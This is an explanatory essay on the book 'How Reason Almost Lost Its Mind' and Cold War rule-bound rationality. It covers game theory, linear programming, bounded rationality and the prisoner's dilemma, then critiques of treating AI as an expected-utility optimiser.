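# "How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind": Cold War Rationality and AI Decision-Making

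## What does the book mean by "Cold War rationality"?

Cold War rationality is a historians' name for a view of reasoning that was common in the American human sciences (economics, psychology, political science, sociology and their neighbours) from the end of the Second World War to the early 1980s. People who held it thought that a rational decision follows rules, and that these rules can be definite enough for a machine to apply. The name comes from *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), by Erickson, Klein, Daston and three colleagues. The book follows the idea through the think tanks, universities and military offices where mathematicians and social scientists tried to work out how to decide well in a world with nuclear weapons, and then through the years when agreement on it broke down.

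The first chapter opens in the home of Merrill Flood, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica that did much of its work for the US Air Force. In 1952 Flood offered his three teenage children a babysitting job through a reverse auction, where the job goes to whoever will do it for the least money, on condition that they tell him how they reached their agreement. He let them form coalitions, so they could have agreed on a high bid and shared the pay. After a week they still had no agreement, and the winning bid was ninety cents. The bid was grossly irrational by the table of pay-offs Flood calculated. He wrote that the children's error was not so much worse than that of "mature nations at war because of inability to split-the-difference". He had noticed similar behaviour many times since August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb.

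Ninety cents is a mistake only if the children cared only about the money, and not about things such as beating a brother or sister. By the early 1950s Flood himself suspected that the theory applied to little beyond trivial parlour games. But according to Erickson and colleagues, he never doubted that rationality would turn out to be a matter of rules, or that the same rules would cover a family, the sale of a used Buick and a nuclear war. The "rational actors" of the period included business firms, chess players, the mafia, computers and superpowers.

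The book was written by four historians of science (Paul Erickson, Lorraine Daston, Rebecca Lemov and Michael Gordin), a historian of economics (Judy Klein) and a philosopher (Thomas Sturm). The review essay *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (Weintraub, 2016) describes how Daston and Gordin brought the group together in Berlin, and how its members drafted separate chapters and then rewrote them all together. The book is about the United States. The Soviet Union had no comparable norm of rationality, as *The historical contingency of rationality* (van Dongen, 2014) points out, although American game theorists assumed that Soviet leaders would reason by the same logic.

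### Rules and judgement

The book argues that the Cold War rationalists disagreed about a great deal but shared a seldom-examined assumption that rationality "could be stated in algorithmic rules". These rules included strategies in game theory, tests of whether a person's preferences are consistent, computer code for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits), and formulas that predict a patient's future from a file instead of relying on the clinician's impression. Cognitive scientists looked for the rules in the way the mind represents a problem.

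The quarrels were about which rules to use. Herbert Simon wanted rules of thumb for people short of time and information, while most economists wanted rules that would give the best possible answer. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that strategists could learn much from zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Even Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, wondered whether cooperation might be more natural than conflict.

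Erickson and colleagues take the meaning of "algorithmic" from the Russian mathematician A. A. Markov, who set three requirements for an algorithm. The first is definiteness, which means that the instructions are precise, anyone can understand them, and they leave nothing to the discretion of whoever carries them out. The second is generality, which means that the algorithm works for a whole range of starting data. The third is conclusiveness, which means that it reaches the result when given proper data. Column addition, as taught in school, meets all three requirements. The pupil carries whenever a column reaches ten, whatever the numbers are, and always ends with the sum.

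A shopkeeper can't use the procedure to decide whether these are the right numbers to add. That takes judgement, the ability to decide how or whether a general rule applies to a particular case. Parents who tell a sitter that bedtime is eight o'clock expect the sitter to use judgement if a child has a fever. They could add an exception for fevers, but the sitter would still have to decide whether it covers a child who feels a little warm. Kant made the general point in the eighteenth century that a rule for applying rules would itself require judgement to apply.

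Older ideals of reason relied on this faculty, and the new rationality was supposed to do without it. Van Dongen explains that the "mind" in the book's title is conscious and sometimes moral deliberation, and that the theory's rational actor follows instructions like a machine processing code, without deliberating. This appealed to the people in this debate because they worried that an accident, a misunderstanding or a mad leader could start a nuclear war. In a passage that Weintraub quotes, the book describes the decisions at stake as "too consequential to be left to human reason alone".

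### Game theory and expected utility

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern launched it as a field in 1944 with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. A game in their sense has players, a set of strategies open to each player, and a pay-off to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that fixes in advance what the player will do in every situation that could arise. Weintraub remarks that once all the players have chosen their strategies, a referee can play the game without them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted the solution of a game to be "a complete set of rules of behavior in all conceivable situations", and they meant this to apply to a whole economy as well as a card game.

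Pay-offs need a unit of measurement. Money is a poor one, because a second million is worth less to most people than the first. The theory uses utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. When the outcome is uncertain, the chooser multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the expected utility is

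EU(*a*) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ)

and the rule is to take the action for which this sum is highest.

Suppose a teenager can take a babysitting job tonight for a sure $2, or hold out for another family, with a 50% chance of earning $5 and a 50% chance of earning nothing. Holding out earns $2.50 on average, which is more than $2. But if the teenager needs $2 for a cinema ticket and values money beyond that less, the utilities might be 0 for nothing, 6 for $2 and 10 for $5. Holding out then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and the sure job has 6, so the rational choice is the sure job.

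Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, rather than assumed, that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, each outcome can be given a numerical utility such that the person always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. One condition is that anyone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. The theory sets no rules about what people should want. Jacob Marschak, an economist at the University of Chicago, saw the conditions as an extension of logic and arithmetic into decision-making, and defined rational behaviour as behaviour that follows all of these rules.

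Expected utility theory is as close as the period came to an algorithm for choosing. Once the utilities and probabilities are known, the rest is multiplication and addition. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory so that a consistent person's choices reveal the probabilities as well as the utilities. The formula doesn't supply the list of actions and outcomes, so someone still has to draw it up.

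### How calculation lost its prestige and regained it

Much of this resembles older ideas. In the seventeenth century, Leibniz imagined a calculus of reasoning that would let people settle disputes by taking up their pens and saying "Let us calculate". In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet calculated how low the risk of wrongful conviction must be in a just society. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed engines to do arithmetic and then more general mathematics.

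Erickson and colleagues think that these figures look like forerunners only in retrospect. Condorcet took as his standard a risk that anyone would run without a second thought, such as crossing from Dover to Calais in calm weather on a sound boat with a competent crew. He started from what sensible people already do and fitted the number to it. Daniel Bernoulli, who worked out an early form of expected utility, based it on subjective preferences and had little interest in mechanical calculation. Babbage is the most telling case because he did build machinery, yet he concluded from his difference engine that even complex computation needs little or no intelligence, and it did not occur to him to call the engine intelligent.

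Most of his contemporaries would have agreed, though people two generations earlier might not have. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people admired rapid arithmetic as a mark of genius in mathematicians such as Gauss and Laplace. Daston traced the change in a 1994 essay. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony applied Adam Smith's division of labour to calculation by breaking long computations into steps so simple that people with little schooling could do them. Calculation became badly paid work, much of it done by women, and later work for machines. An 1842 account of Babbage's planned analytical engine separated the "mechanical branch" of mathematics from "the domain of understanding". Philosophers would not have chosen this kind of rule-following as a model of good reasoning.

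The recovery began in mathematics. One of the fullest mathematical dictionaries of the mid-nineteenth century has no entry for algorithms. Logicians then extended algorithms from arithmetic to logic, and in the early twentieth century to the foundations of all mathematical proof. Computers followed in the 1940s. "How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind" argues that neither development is enough to explain why social scientists came to see rules as the core of rationality, and that the rest of the explanation lies in the Cold War. In its account of the project, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, where the group met, lists the ingredients as lavish funding, new institutions such as RAND, a network of summer schools and conferences, and the fear of annihilation.

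Van Dongen finds this part of the book thin. It remains unclear to him why anyone expected methods in the style of game theory to work in a war room when they had so few practical successes. He suggests that elites may have favoured the new rationality because its early conclusions suited them, and he compares two scientists. The physicist Niels Bohr argued that the atomic bomb obliged nations to be open about nuclear knowledge. Churchill thought him a security risk, and by 1950 nobody in power was listening to him. Von Neumann, by contrast, chaired an Air Force panel that recommended long-range nuclear missiles in 1954, and he received the Medal of Freedom. Van Dongen calls his explanation only a hypothesis. It would account for the military's patronage better than for the spread of the same ideas through psychology, and he concedes that the rationalist style later produced dissenting conclusions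 too.

### One rationality or several?

According to Weintraub, *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* openly aims to make the label "Cold War rationality" stick. It also concedes that the people the label covers were not "a unified program, much less a school". The Max Planck Institute describes "a loose conglomerate" that included game theory, nuclear strategy, operations research, systems analysis and experimental social psychology, among other fields. Michael Rossi, in a review that the University of Chicago Press quotes on its page for the book, agrees that the scholars were far-flung and heterogeneous and that one austere concept of rationality underpinned their work.

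A 2017 review in *History of the Human Sciences* praises *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* for showing how varied Cold War rationality was, but objects that the book defines it broadly and then argues as if rational choice theory, meaning game theory and expected utility, were the real thing. The book's full description of Cold War rationality includes self-interested individuals in conflict, drastic simplification and an impersonal step-by-step route to a solution. Few of the book's own cases fit that description. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed rules for winding down the arms race through small reciprocal concessions, which the book admits were less algorithmic than the search for an equilibrium in a game. Robert Bales, who recorded small groups in conversation through one-way mirrors at Harvard, apparently neither looked for decision rules nor found any.

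RAND itself was divided. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of the political and military war games that RAND staff devised in the 1950s, compares a game built by the mathematicians with one built by the social scientists. Players in the mathematicians' game launched nuclear weapons quickly. The social scientists made their game far more realistic, so that it engaged the players' emotions, and its players held back. Their game is hard to describe as an attempt to reduce decisions to rules that anyone could apply without discretion, even though it came from the institution that the label "Cold War rationality" fits best.

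Game theory, the centrepiece of Cold War rationality, was also a mixture. In his own history of the subject, which Weintraub reviews alongside the joint book, Erickson calls it a cluster of metaphors, notations and techniques held together by accidents of history. Von Neumann and Morgenstern intended it as an alternative to the naive optimisation they saw in the economics of their day. But within a few years, mathematicians working on military contracts had turned the theory of two-person zero-sum games into a branch of optimisation.

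The definition in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* answers part of this objection. It does not require a common doctrine, so the quarrels between Simon and the economists, or between Schelling and the enthusiasts for zero-sum games, do not undermine it. Osgood, Bales and the social scientists' war game are harder to fit, because in those cases the shared assumption itself looks weak. The epilogue describes Cold War rationality as "a single battlefield of contestation", which is easier to defend because people can fight on one battlefield without agreeing on anything. But if the label refers to an argument, it cannot also imply that everyone in the argument believed in algorithmic rules. The stronger claim that they shared this belief holds well for game theory, expected utility and linear programming, and only loosely for the rest.

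Some of the unease about labels like "Cold War rationality" comes from a concern about blame. In *Defending Cold War Science*, Wolfe recalls a meeting at which historians objected to the phrase "Cold War social science" because decolonisation, civil rights and older traditions had also shaped those fields. Wolfe came to think that the critics were hearing an accusation of complicity with the military, and defends the phrase as a description that need not accuse anyone. "Almost lost its mind" sounds less neutral. The *History of the Human Sciences* reviewer takes it as a sign that the authors dislike rational choice theory and think its time has passed, and asks what reasonable alternative they have in mind. The main rivals to expected utility that decision theorists are now developing, such as prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses, are also formal models. The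 reviewer considers them closer to Cold War rationality than to the mindful reason it displaced.

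## How did rule-bound rationality work in practice, and where did it break down?

The most practical attempts to decide by rule began with military supply. In June 1947 the US Air Force set up a group, later named Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs), to plan its operations by high-speed computation. A "program" meant a schedule of actions and the supplies they would consume, not computer code. George Dantzig, the group's chief mathematician, gave the planners' problem a mathematical form called linear programming.

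### Linear programming and the Berlin airlift

A linear program has an objective, which is a quantity to maximize or minimize, and a set of constraints, which are limits on resources. A plan that stays within all the limits is feasible, and the solution is the feasible plan with the best value of the objective.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. An air force supplies a city with *x* flights a day by small planes, which carry 3 tons each, and *y* flights by large planes, which carry 8 tons. The city's airfield can take 40 landings a day. The mechanics can work 100 hours a day, and each flight costs them 1 hour for a small plane and 4 hours for a large one. The problem is to

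maximise 3*x* + 8*y*

subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 40, *x* + 4*y* ≤ 100, and *x*, *y* ≥ 0.

If the planner sends only large planes, the mechanics run out of hours after 25 flights. The city gets 200 tons, and 15 landing slots stay empty. Forty small planes deliver only 120 tons. Twenty flights of each kind use every slot and every hour and deliver 220 tons, the most any feasible plan can deliver.

On a graph, the feasible plans fill a four-sided area. Because the objective and the limits are all linear, a best plan always lies at one of the corners. Dantzig's simplex method starts at a corner and keeps moving along edges to better ones until no neighbouring corner is better. Here it can go from no flights (0 tons) to 25 large planes (200 tons) to the mixed plan (220 tons), where it stops. The procedure is the same for problems with thousands of variables, which nobody can graph.

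When Dantzig presented this work in 1948, the economist Harold Hotelling objected that "the world is nonlinear". For example, landings might slow down as the runway gets crowded, so doubling the flights would not double the deliveries. According to a biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), von Neumann defended the flustered Dantzig by saying that one should use the model if an application satisfies its axioms, and otherwise not. Von Neumann was right, but somebody still has to judge whether a particular runway satisfies the axioms.

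The Berlin airlift gave SCOOP a real problem of this kind. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land and water routes to West Berlin, and the Western allies supplied the city by air until the blockade ended the following May. A course handout from the University of Virginia counts 277,804 flights and over 2.3 million tons of supplies, and credits linear programming with optimising the transport. But Vahrenkamp (2023) argues in *Mathematical Management* that the airlift model was used neither to prepare nor to run the operation, because it had 3,600 variables and the United States had only two large digital computers in 1948, both with tiny memories.

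The evidence favours Vahrenkamp on this point. *Listening to Reason* (2014), a Mary Baldwin College article based on an interview with Judy Klein, reports that the Air Force tested SCOOP's methods during the airlift but lacked the computing capacity to optimise the operation with them. Even the UNIVAC computer that the Air Force accepted in June 1952 could only solve problems with up to 250 equations and 500 variables, according to INFORMS (2007), the professional society for operations research.

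SCOOP's planners settled for plans that were workable but that they knew were not optimal. Klein explains in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* that they broke their problems down into "triangular" models. They started with a war plan from the top of the Defense Department, worked out the flying it required, and then worked out the fuel, bombs, spare parts and people needed for that flying. Each line depended only on the lines above it, so they could calculate the lines one at a time instead of solving all the equations together. The calculations followed the order in which commands passed down the Air Force.

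### Simon's bounded rationality

Herbert Simon met the same shortage at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where the Air Force and later the Navy paid for research on planning inside firms. The Navy project studied a paint factory that regularly made about 1,500 items. The researchers wanted a rule for setting production and employment each month. The rule had to be simple enough for a middle manager to set up in a few hours with a desk calculator, and for someone without mathematical training to update in five minutes.

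They got there by simplifying the costs. Suppose the factory stocks *q* gallons, sales turn out to be *D*, and the cost of the mismatch is (*q* − *D*)². The expected cost is then

(*q* − E[*D*])² + Var(*D*)

where E[*D*] is the average of the possible sales figures, weighted by probability, and Var(*D*) measures how widely they spread. The manager can't change the spread, so the best stock is E[*D*]. One forecast does the work of a whole probability distribution. Simon proved a more general version of this result for plans that run over many months.

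The team compared its rule with six years of the factory's actual performance and concluded that the rule would have cut costs by 8.5% a year. Even if the team had overestimated the costs by 100% or underestimated them by half, the results would have been only 11% more expensive than with correct estimates.

Simon concluded that if well-funded experts had to simplify a paint factory before they could optimise it, economists had no grounds for assuming that ordinary consumers and firms optimised in the real world. In a 1953 paper for RAND, he gave the example of a chess player, who can't trace every possible continuation but can sort positions into "clearly won", "clearly lost" and "clearly drawn", and look for a good move instead of the best one. He later called this satisficing, and in 1957 he gave the name "bounded rationality" to decision-making under limits of time, information and computing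 power.

Simon's student John Muth drew the opposite conclusion from the same factory. Muth argued that economic models "do not assume enough rationality", and proposed that firms' expectations match, on average, the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Klein points out that Muth needed Simon's shortcut about costs to prove his case. Muth's idea, known as rational expectations, came to dominate macroeconomics.

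Daston argues in *Simon and the Sirens* that bounded rationality is an incomplete break with calculation as the model of reason, because Simon still treats reasoning as a way of economising. On this view, the reasoner tries to reach a given end with the fewest possible means, and deliberation becomes a luxury. She cites a rehearsal of the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell. Simon gave index cards to his wife, his children and some graduate students, and each of them acted as one component of the program. Together they could produce a proof without any of them having to understand it.

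Daston distinguishes between acknowledging the limits of one's reasoning, which she compares to admitting bad eyesight, and deliberately restricting it, which she compares to wearing a blindfold. Some of her examples are clearly deliberate restrictions, such as the ancient physicians who refused on principle to think about the hidden causes of disease. Simon's work on the paint factory was closer to the first case, since he had a desk calculator and poor data. Her argument is stronger on goals. Satisficing and maximising both require a goal, and neither involves asking whether the goal is worth having. Daston's example is Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. Economic rationality provides a way to judge whether the rope was a good means to that end, but not whether hearing the Sirens was worth wanting.

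### The prisoner's dilemma

Unlike the paint factory problem, game theory dealt with opponents trying to outguess each other. In January 1950, Merrill Flood and his RAND colleague Melvin Dresher devised a game to test the theory. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story that gave the game its name, the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners must decide separately whether to confess. Whatever the other does, each does better by confessing, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

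Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reprints the original payoffs, in cents. With the choices labelled "cooperate" and "defect", as later writers call them, they are:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | Row ½, Column 1 | Row −1, Column 2 |
| **Row defects** | Row 1, Column −1 | Row 0, Column ½ |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 by defecting and ½ by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. So Row should defect either way. Column should too, because defecting gets Column 2 instead of 1 if Row cooperates, and ½ instead of −1 if Row defects. When both defect, Row gets 0 and Column gets ½, although they would have got ½ and 1 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their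 own choice.

Flood and Dresher had one pair play the game 100 times, communicating only through their moves. The players were the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams, the head of RAND's mathematics department, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners’ Dilemma*. If both had always defected, the row player would have earned nothing and the column player 50 cents. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents, respectively. Given the payoffs, both must have cooperated in exactly 60 of the 100 rounds. In a story by the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), the mathematician tried to cooperate first, Alchian was slow to respond, and cooperation broke down just before the end.

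Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people tend not to play equilibrium strategies. They thought a split-the-difference principle would explain such games better, and in *Some Experimental Games* (1958), Flood proposed adding one to the theory.

John Nash, whose equilibrium Flood and Dresher were testing, replied that they had really run one long game with many moves. In a long game, a player can cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. If both players do this, neither gains by defecting early, as long as they don't know when the game will end. If they know which round is last, this argument fails. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in round 100, so nobody has a reason to protect cooperation in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Nash thought 100 rounds were too many for people to reason this through. He was more struck by how much money the players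 had wasted, and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational." Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their interpretation.

Nash was right about the design, and one pair of players can't prove much anyway. But his defence leaves a serious gap for anyone who wants a complete set of rules. In a game with no known end, constant defection and cooperation until betrayal are both equilibria, so the players can no longer use the theory to choose between them.

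Later experiments gave conflicting results. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that some laboratories reported little cooperation in repeated play and others much more, and attributed the contradiction to differences in technique between economists and psychologists. The mathematician John Milnor had already lost interest in mathematical models of social interaction after helping to run experiments with larger groups at RAND in 1952, according to a passage from Sylvia Nasar's biography of Nash quoted in *Milnor, Nash, and Game Theory at RAND* (2015).

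### From the matrix to the arms race

With new labels, the matrix became a model of the arms race. "Cooperate" became "disarm", "defect" became "arm", and the players became the United States and the Soviet Union. Each is safer with more weapons whatever the other does, but if both arm, both end up poorer and in more danger than if neither had. The model explains how two governments that both want peace could still end up in an arms race. It also assumes that each superpower is a single player with two options, and that both prefer mutual disarmament to mutual armament. People who disagreed about the Cold War often disagreed about these assumptions.

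Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist at the University of Michigan, ran some of the most extensive experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and became a leading critic of its use in strategy. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), he objected that strategists had no sound way to assign a probability to nuclear war, because probabilities usually rest on how often something has happened, and a nuclear war between superpowers had never happened. He also argued that strategists who assume their opponent is hostile will act in ways that provoke hostility, and so will never find out whether the assumption was true. He thought the dilemma itself showed the limits of strategic reasoning, because two players who each calculate correctly do worse than two who trust each other.

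Rapoport still worked with the matrix. According to Goederle's (2016) review, *Erickson et al.: How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, the book complains that he concentrated on the players' interactions and neglected their personalities, while another experimenter, Morton Deutsch, did the reverse. Both broke decisions into pieces they could formalise.

The psychologist Charles Osgood started from the state of the decision-maker. He thought that fear and tension narrow the mind. People under severe stress consider fewer options, fall back on stereotypes and see every move by an enemy as a threat. Leaders in that condition can't be relied on to negotiate their way out of an arms race, so the tension has to come down first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he set out a plan called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side should:

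- announce a series of conciliatory steps in advance and invite the other side to respond in kind;
- carry out each step on schedule, without waiting for a promise in return;
- keep each step small enough to preserve its ability to retaliate, and easy for the other side to verify;
- continue for some time even if the other side does nothing;
- take larger steps as the other side reciprocates, and resist firmly if it tries to exploit them.

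Applying these rules takes a good deal of judgement. Somebody has to decide how small is small enough, and whether an ambiguous Soviet move counts as a response. Robert Bales's laboratory at Harvard tried to leave less to the observer's judgement by sorting everything people did in small groups into twelve categories, such as "Agrees" and "Shows Tension". Van Dongen notes that Bales also worked for RAND on air defence, believing that the same scheme could describe how crews track and respond to enemy aircraft.

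### How the programme lost its hold

Rule-bound rationality declined partly for political reasons. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science dates the decline from the mid-1970s, when détente made the nuclear stand-off less frightening and defeat in Vietnam discredited the "action intellectuals" who had promised victory through the new rationality. Goederle stresses a cause within the research, the widening gap between the formal standards and what people actually did.

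The French economist Maurice Allais had already found evidence of that gap in 1953, when he asked people to make two choices. The first was between 100 million francs for certain (A) and a gamble (B) with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of 100 million (C) and a 10% chance of 500 million (D), each paying nothing otherwise. Many people chose A and D.

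No one who maximises expected utility can do that. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Choosing A over B means that

*u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.89*u*(100)

and subtracting 0.89*u*(100) from both sides leaves

0.11*u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500)

which says that C is better than D. The people who chose A and D broke the rule however much or little they valued money.

From the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built a large research programme on systematic errors of this kind. In one well-known experiment, most people thought a woman with a history of political activism was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

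Such results refute expected utility and probability theory as descriptions of how people think, but not as standards for how they should think. A pupil's mistake in addition is not evidence against arithmetic, and a psychologist who calls an answer an error has already accepted a rule that makes it one. Van Dongen describes how researchers treated other failings the same way, including groupthink, Irving Janis's term for how a close-knit group's wish to agree can suppress doubts. Researchers used these findings to identify where decisions needed correcting, and they kept the same standards.

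Experiments alone couldn't settle whether the benchmark was right, but Allais thought they could help define rational behaviour as well as test theories of it. On that view, if thoughtful people keep choosing A and D, the rule may be wrong. Van Dongen dates the wider change to the 1980s, when the idea took hold that logic and algorithms need not be the only standard of good reasoning. Daston mentions supporting research in Simon's tradition, which found that simple rules of thumb sometimes give better results than complicated models that try to optimise. In those cases, it makes little sense to call the rule of thumb a mistake.

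### What the methods achieved

*George B. Dantzig (1914–2005)*, by Cottle, Johnson and Wets, quotes the preface to Dantzig's 1963 textbook, where he held that a theory must in the end be judged by whether it can deal with the problems that gave rise to it. Linear programming could not pass that test in 1948, but within a few years it did well in oil refineries. William Cooper and Abraham Charnes, working at Carnegie with Air Force funding, used it to blend aviation fuel. At first they needed a trained mathematician at every stage, because the calculation could get stuck. Charnes then found a general way around the problem, which made the work a mechanical routine. He and Cooper later advised more than 100 companies and government agencies. A forecasting method from the paint factory project also became one of the most widely used in business.

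Vahrenkamp takes a much harsher view of operations research. He sees it as a military-backed movement of mathematicians whose methods industry was reluctant to use. His criticism fits many of the field's elaborate models, but the refineries are a clear exception. However, they suited linear programming unusually well, because an oil company knows its costs and can measure its ingredients and check the blend.

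Vahrenkamp (2018), in *Nominal Science without Data*, says that nobody has published an application of game theory to a social problem using payoffs drawn from empirical research. Nuclear strategy certainly never had such payoffs. But the criticism is too severe for game theory as a whole, because since the 1990s game theorists have helped governments design auctions for radio frequencies, where the government writes the rules and companies bid in money.

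## How is this history used to question the idea of AI as an optimiser?

AI theory's version of the rational actor is the rational agent, which textbooks define as a system that picks the action with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. Critics of Cold War rationality think this standard leaves out most of what reasoning involves, and some of them now make the same complaint about AI. A few build on "How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind", while others reach similar conclusions through machine learning or philosophy.

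### The rational agent in AI theory

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) traces the formal definition of a perfectly rational agent to Frank Ramsey's 1931 work and to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Early AI researchers mostly used a logical version, which John McCarthy proposed in 1958 and in which an agent should take any action that it believes will certainly achieve one of its goals. This version doesn't include probabilities or a way to weigh one goal against another.

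Russell and Subramanian thought both versions required the impossible. Choosing an action requires computation, which takes time, so no agent in a realistic environment can do the best thing at every instant. A chess program built to eventually find the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It could first work out which calculations are worth doing, but that also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

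Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality, under which the designer looks for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, without requiring each action to be the best one. This can change the answer in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, players with unlimited reasoning power defect from the start because they reason backward from the end. Nash thought this argument was too long for people to follow over 100 rounds. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, if the number of internal states each has is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

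Bounded optimality is still a kind of optimisation, and somebody still has to supply the utilities, but the designer now does the optimising. The best program for a small machine might be a few rules of thumb that never calculate an expected utility, so an agent can be the product of optimisation without being an optimiser.

### Thick and thin rules

Heron's review essay *Critique of Pure Mindlessness* makes the most direct use of the book in this debate. Heron reads the book together with Daston's later *Rules* (2022) and asks what has happened to the idea of reason in an age of AI. Daston distinguishes thick rules, which come with examples, exceptions and room for discretion, from thin rules, which people are meant to apply without any of these.

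Her example of a thick rule is the Rule of Saint Benedict, which regulates monastery life down to the meals. Chapter 40 sets a ration of one cup of wine a day but lets the abbot grant more if work or summer heat requires it. His discretion is part of the rule, and the monks learn discretion by imitating him. For centuries, a "rule" could be a model to copy as well as an instruction to carry out.

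Thin rules work only where conditions stay the same from one case to the next. Governments and other institutions work hard to make traffic and spelling uniform enough for these rules. When that stability breaks down, as in a pandemic, thick rules come back, and Heron doubts that people still have the skill to adapt them.

Heron also thinks the rise of the algorithm has made judgement look suspect. In 1969 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists learn to solve new problems by seeing them as similar to worked examples, and that they can't state what they have learned as rules. Kuhn's critics took this as a defence of irrationality. Heron thinks their reaction shows how far people had come to equate reason with explicit rules.

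### Recht on what optimisation can do

Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells a similar history in *The Irrational Decision* (2026). He calls treating decisions as problems of optimisation and statistical risk "mathematical rationality". Farrell (2026), in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, says Recht's book is a little like what "How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind" might have been with more statistics and operations research and less economics, though he doesn't say that Recht relied on the earlier book.

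One of Recht's examples is an early attempt to find the cheapest adequate diet for Americans. According to Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, the answer was a diet of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans that cost less than $40 a year. The arithmetic was correct, but nobody had written down that people want to enjoy their food. In the BCG Henderson Institute conversation *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Recht says it is hard to write down every rule and nuance one wants to capture, and tempting to try.

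Chip design went much better. Engineers simplified a chip into standard blocks so that an algorithm could search for good ways to arrange them. This produced faster chips, which ran more powerful algorithms that helped to design the next chips. Recht points out that engineers can seal a chip off from the world and control everything in it. A city is harder to optimise because the people in it do not behave like standard blocks.

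Recht thinks that each mathematical tool has a "sweet spot". Nobody needs statistics to judge a treatment that always works, and statistics can't help much when results vary too wildly. Machine learning is most useful for problems with no neat solution but enough regularity for an approximate one. According to Farrell, Recht doesn't think there is a satisfactory way to identify these problems in advance, so engineers have to build the system to find out whether it works.

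In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple statistical formulas often predicted patients' outcomes better than clinicians did. Recht accepts this finding only for cases with clear outcomes, good data and similar past cases for comparison. He argues that these conditions also make a task easy to automate. If researchers can specify the actions, the outcomes and the measure of success precisely enough to score a contest between people and machines, they have already done much of the work of building a machine that wins. Such contests therefore favour machines and provide little evidence about tasks that nobody knows how to score.

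Recht's third point is about disagreement. Suppose a town can afford either a playground or a fire station. The following scores are invented. The playground gets 8 for family life and 2 for safety, and the fire station gets 3 and 7. If *w* is the weight on family life and 1 − *w* the weight on safety, the totals are

playground: 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*

fire station: 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*

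The playground wins if *w* is above one half, and the fire station wins if it is below. A computer can find the winner for any *w*, but the parents and the shopkeepers will now argue about *w*. In Recht's words, "we can't optimize a trade-off". The formula may help people see what they disagree about, but they have to settle *w* themselves, for example by a vote or a compromise.

Other machine-learning researchers recognise the problem. In *The Irrational Decision by Recht*, Cho (2026) writes that years of minimising average errors had begun to shape his own thinking. He adds that people often invent a flawed stand-in for what they want and treat it as the objective. He also writes that they apply a result that is best on average to individuals it may not suit.

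Recht's argument is weaker as an argument about computers. Many of his targets, such as rigid hypothesis testing in medicine and policies drawn from behavioural economics, need only pencil and paper. One of the successes he cites, the system that matches American medical graduates to hospitals, used no computers until 1997, nearly 50 years after it began. Before that, the organisers did the matching in a single day of phone calls. This is a problem for Recht's subtitle, *How We Gave Computers the Power to Choose for Us*, but less of a problem for the history in "How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind", where an algorithmic rule is one that a person or a machine can follow equally well.

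### Values that don't fit on one scale

The playground example assumes that each person has a weight in mind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people often don't. Their argument is philosophical and doesn't depend on the history. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Such a person may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equal.

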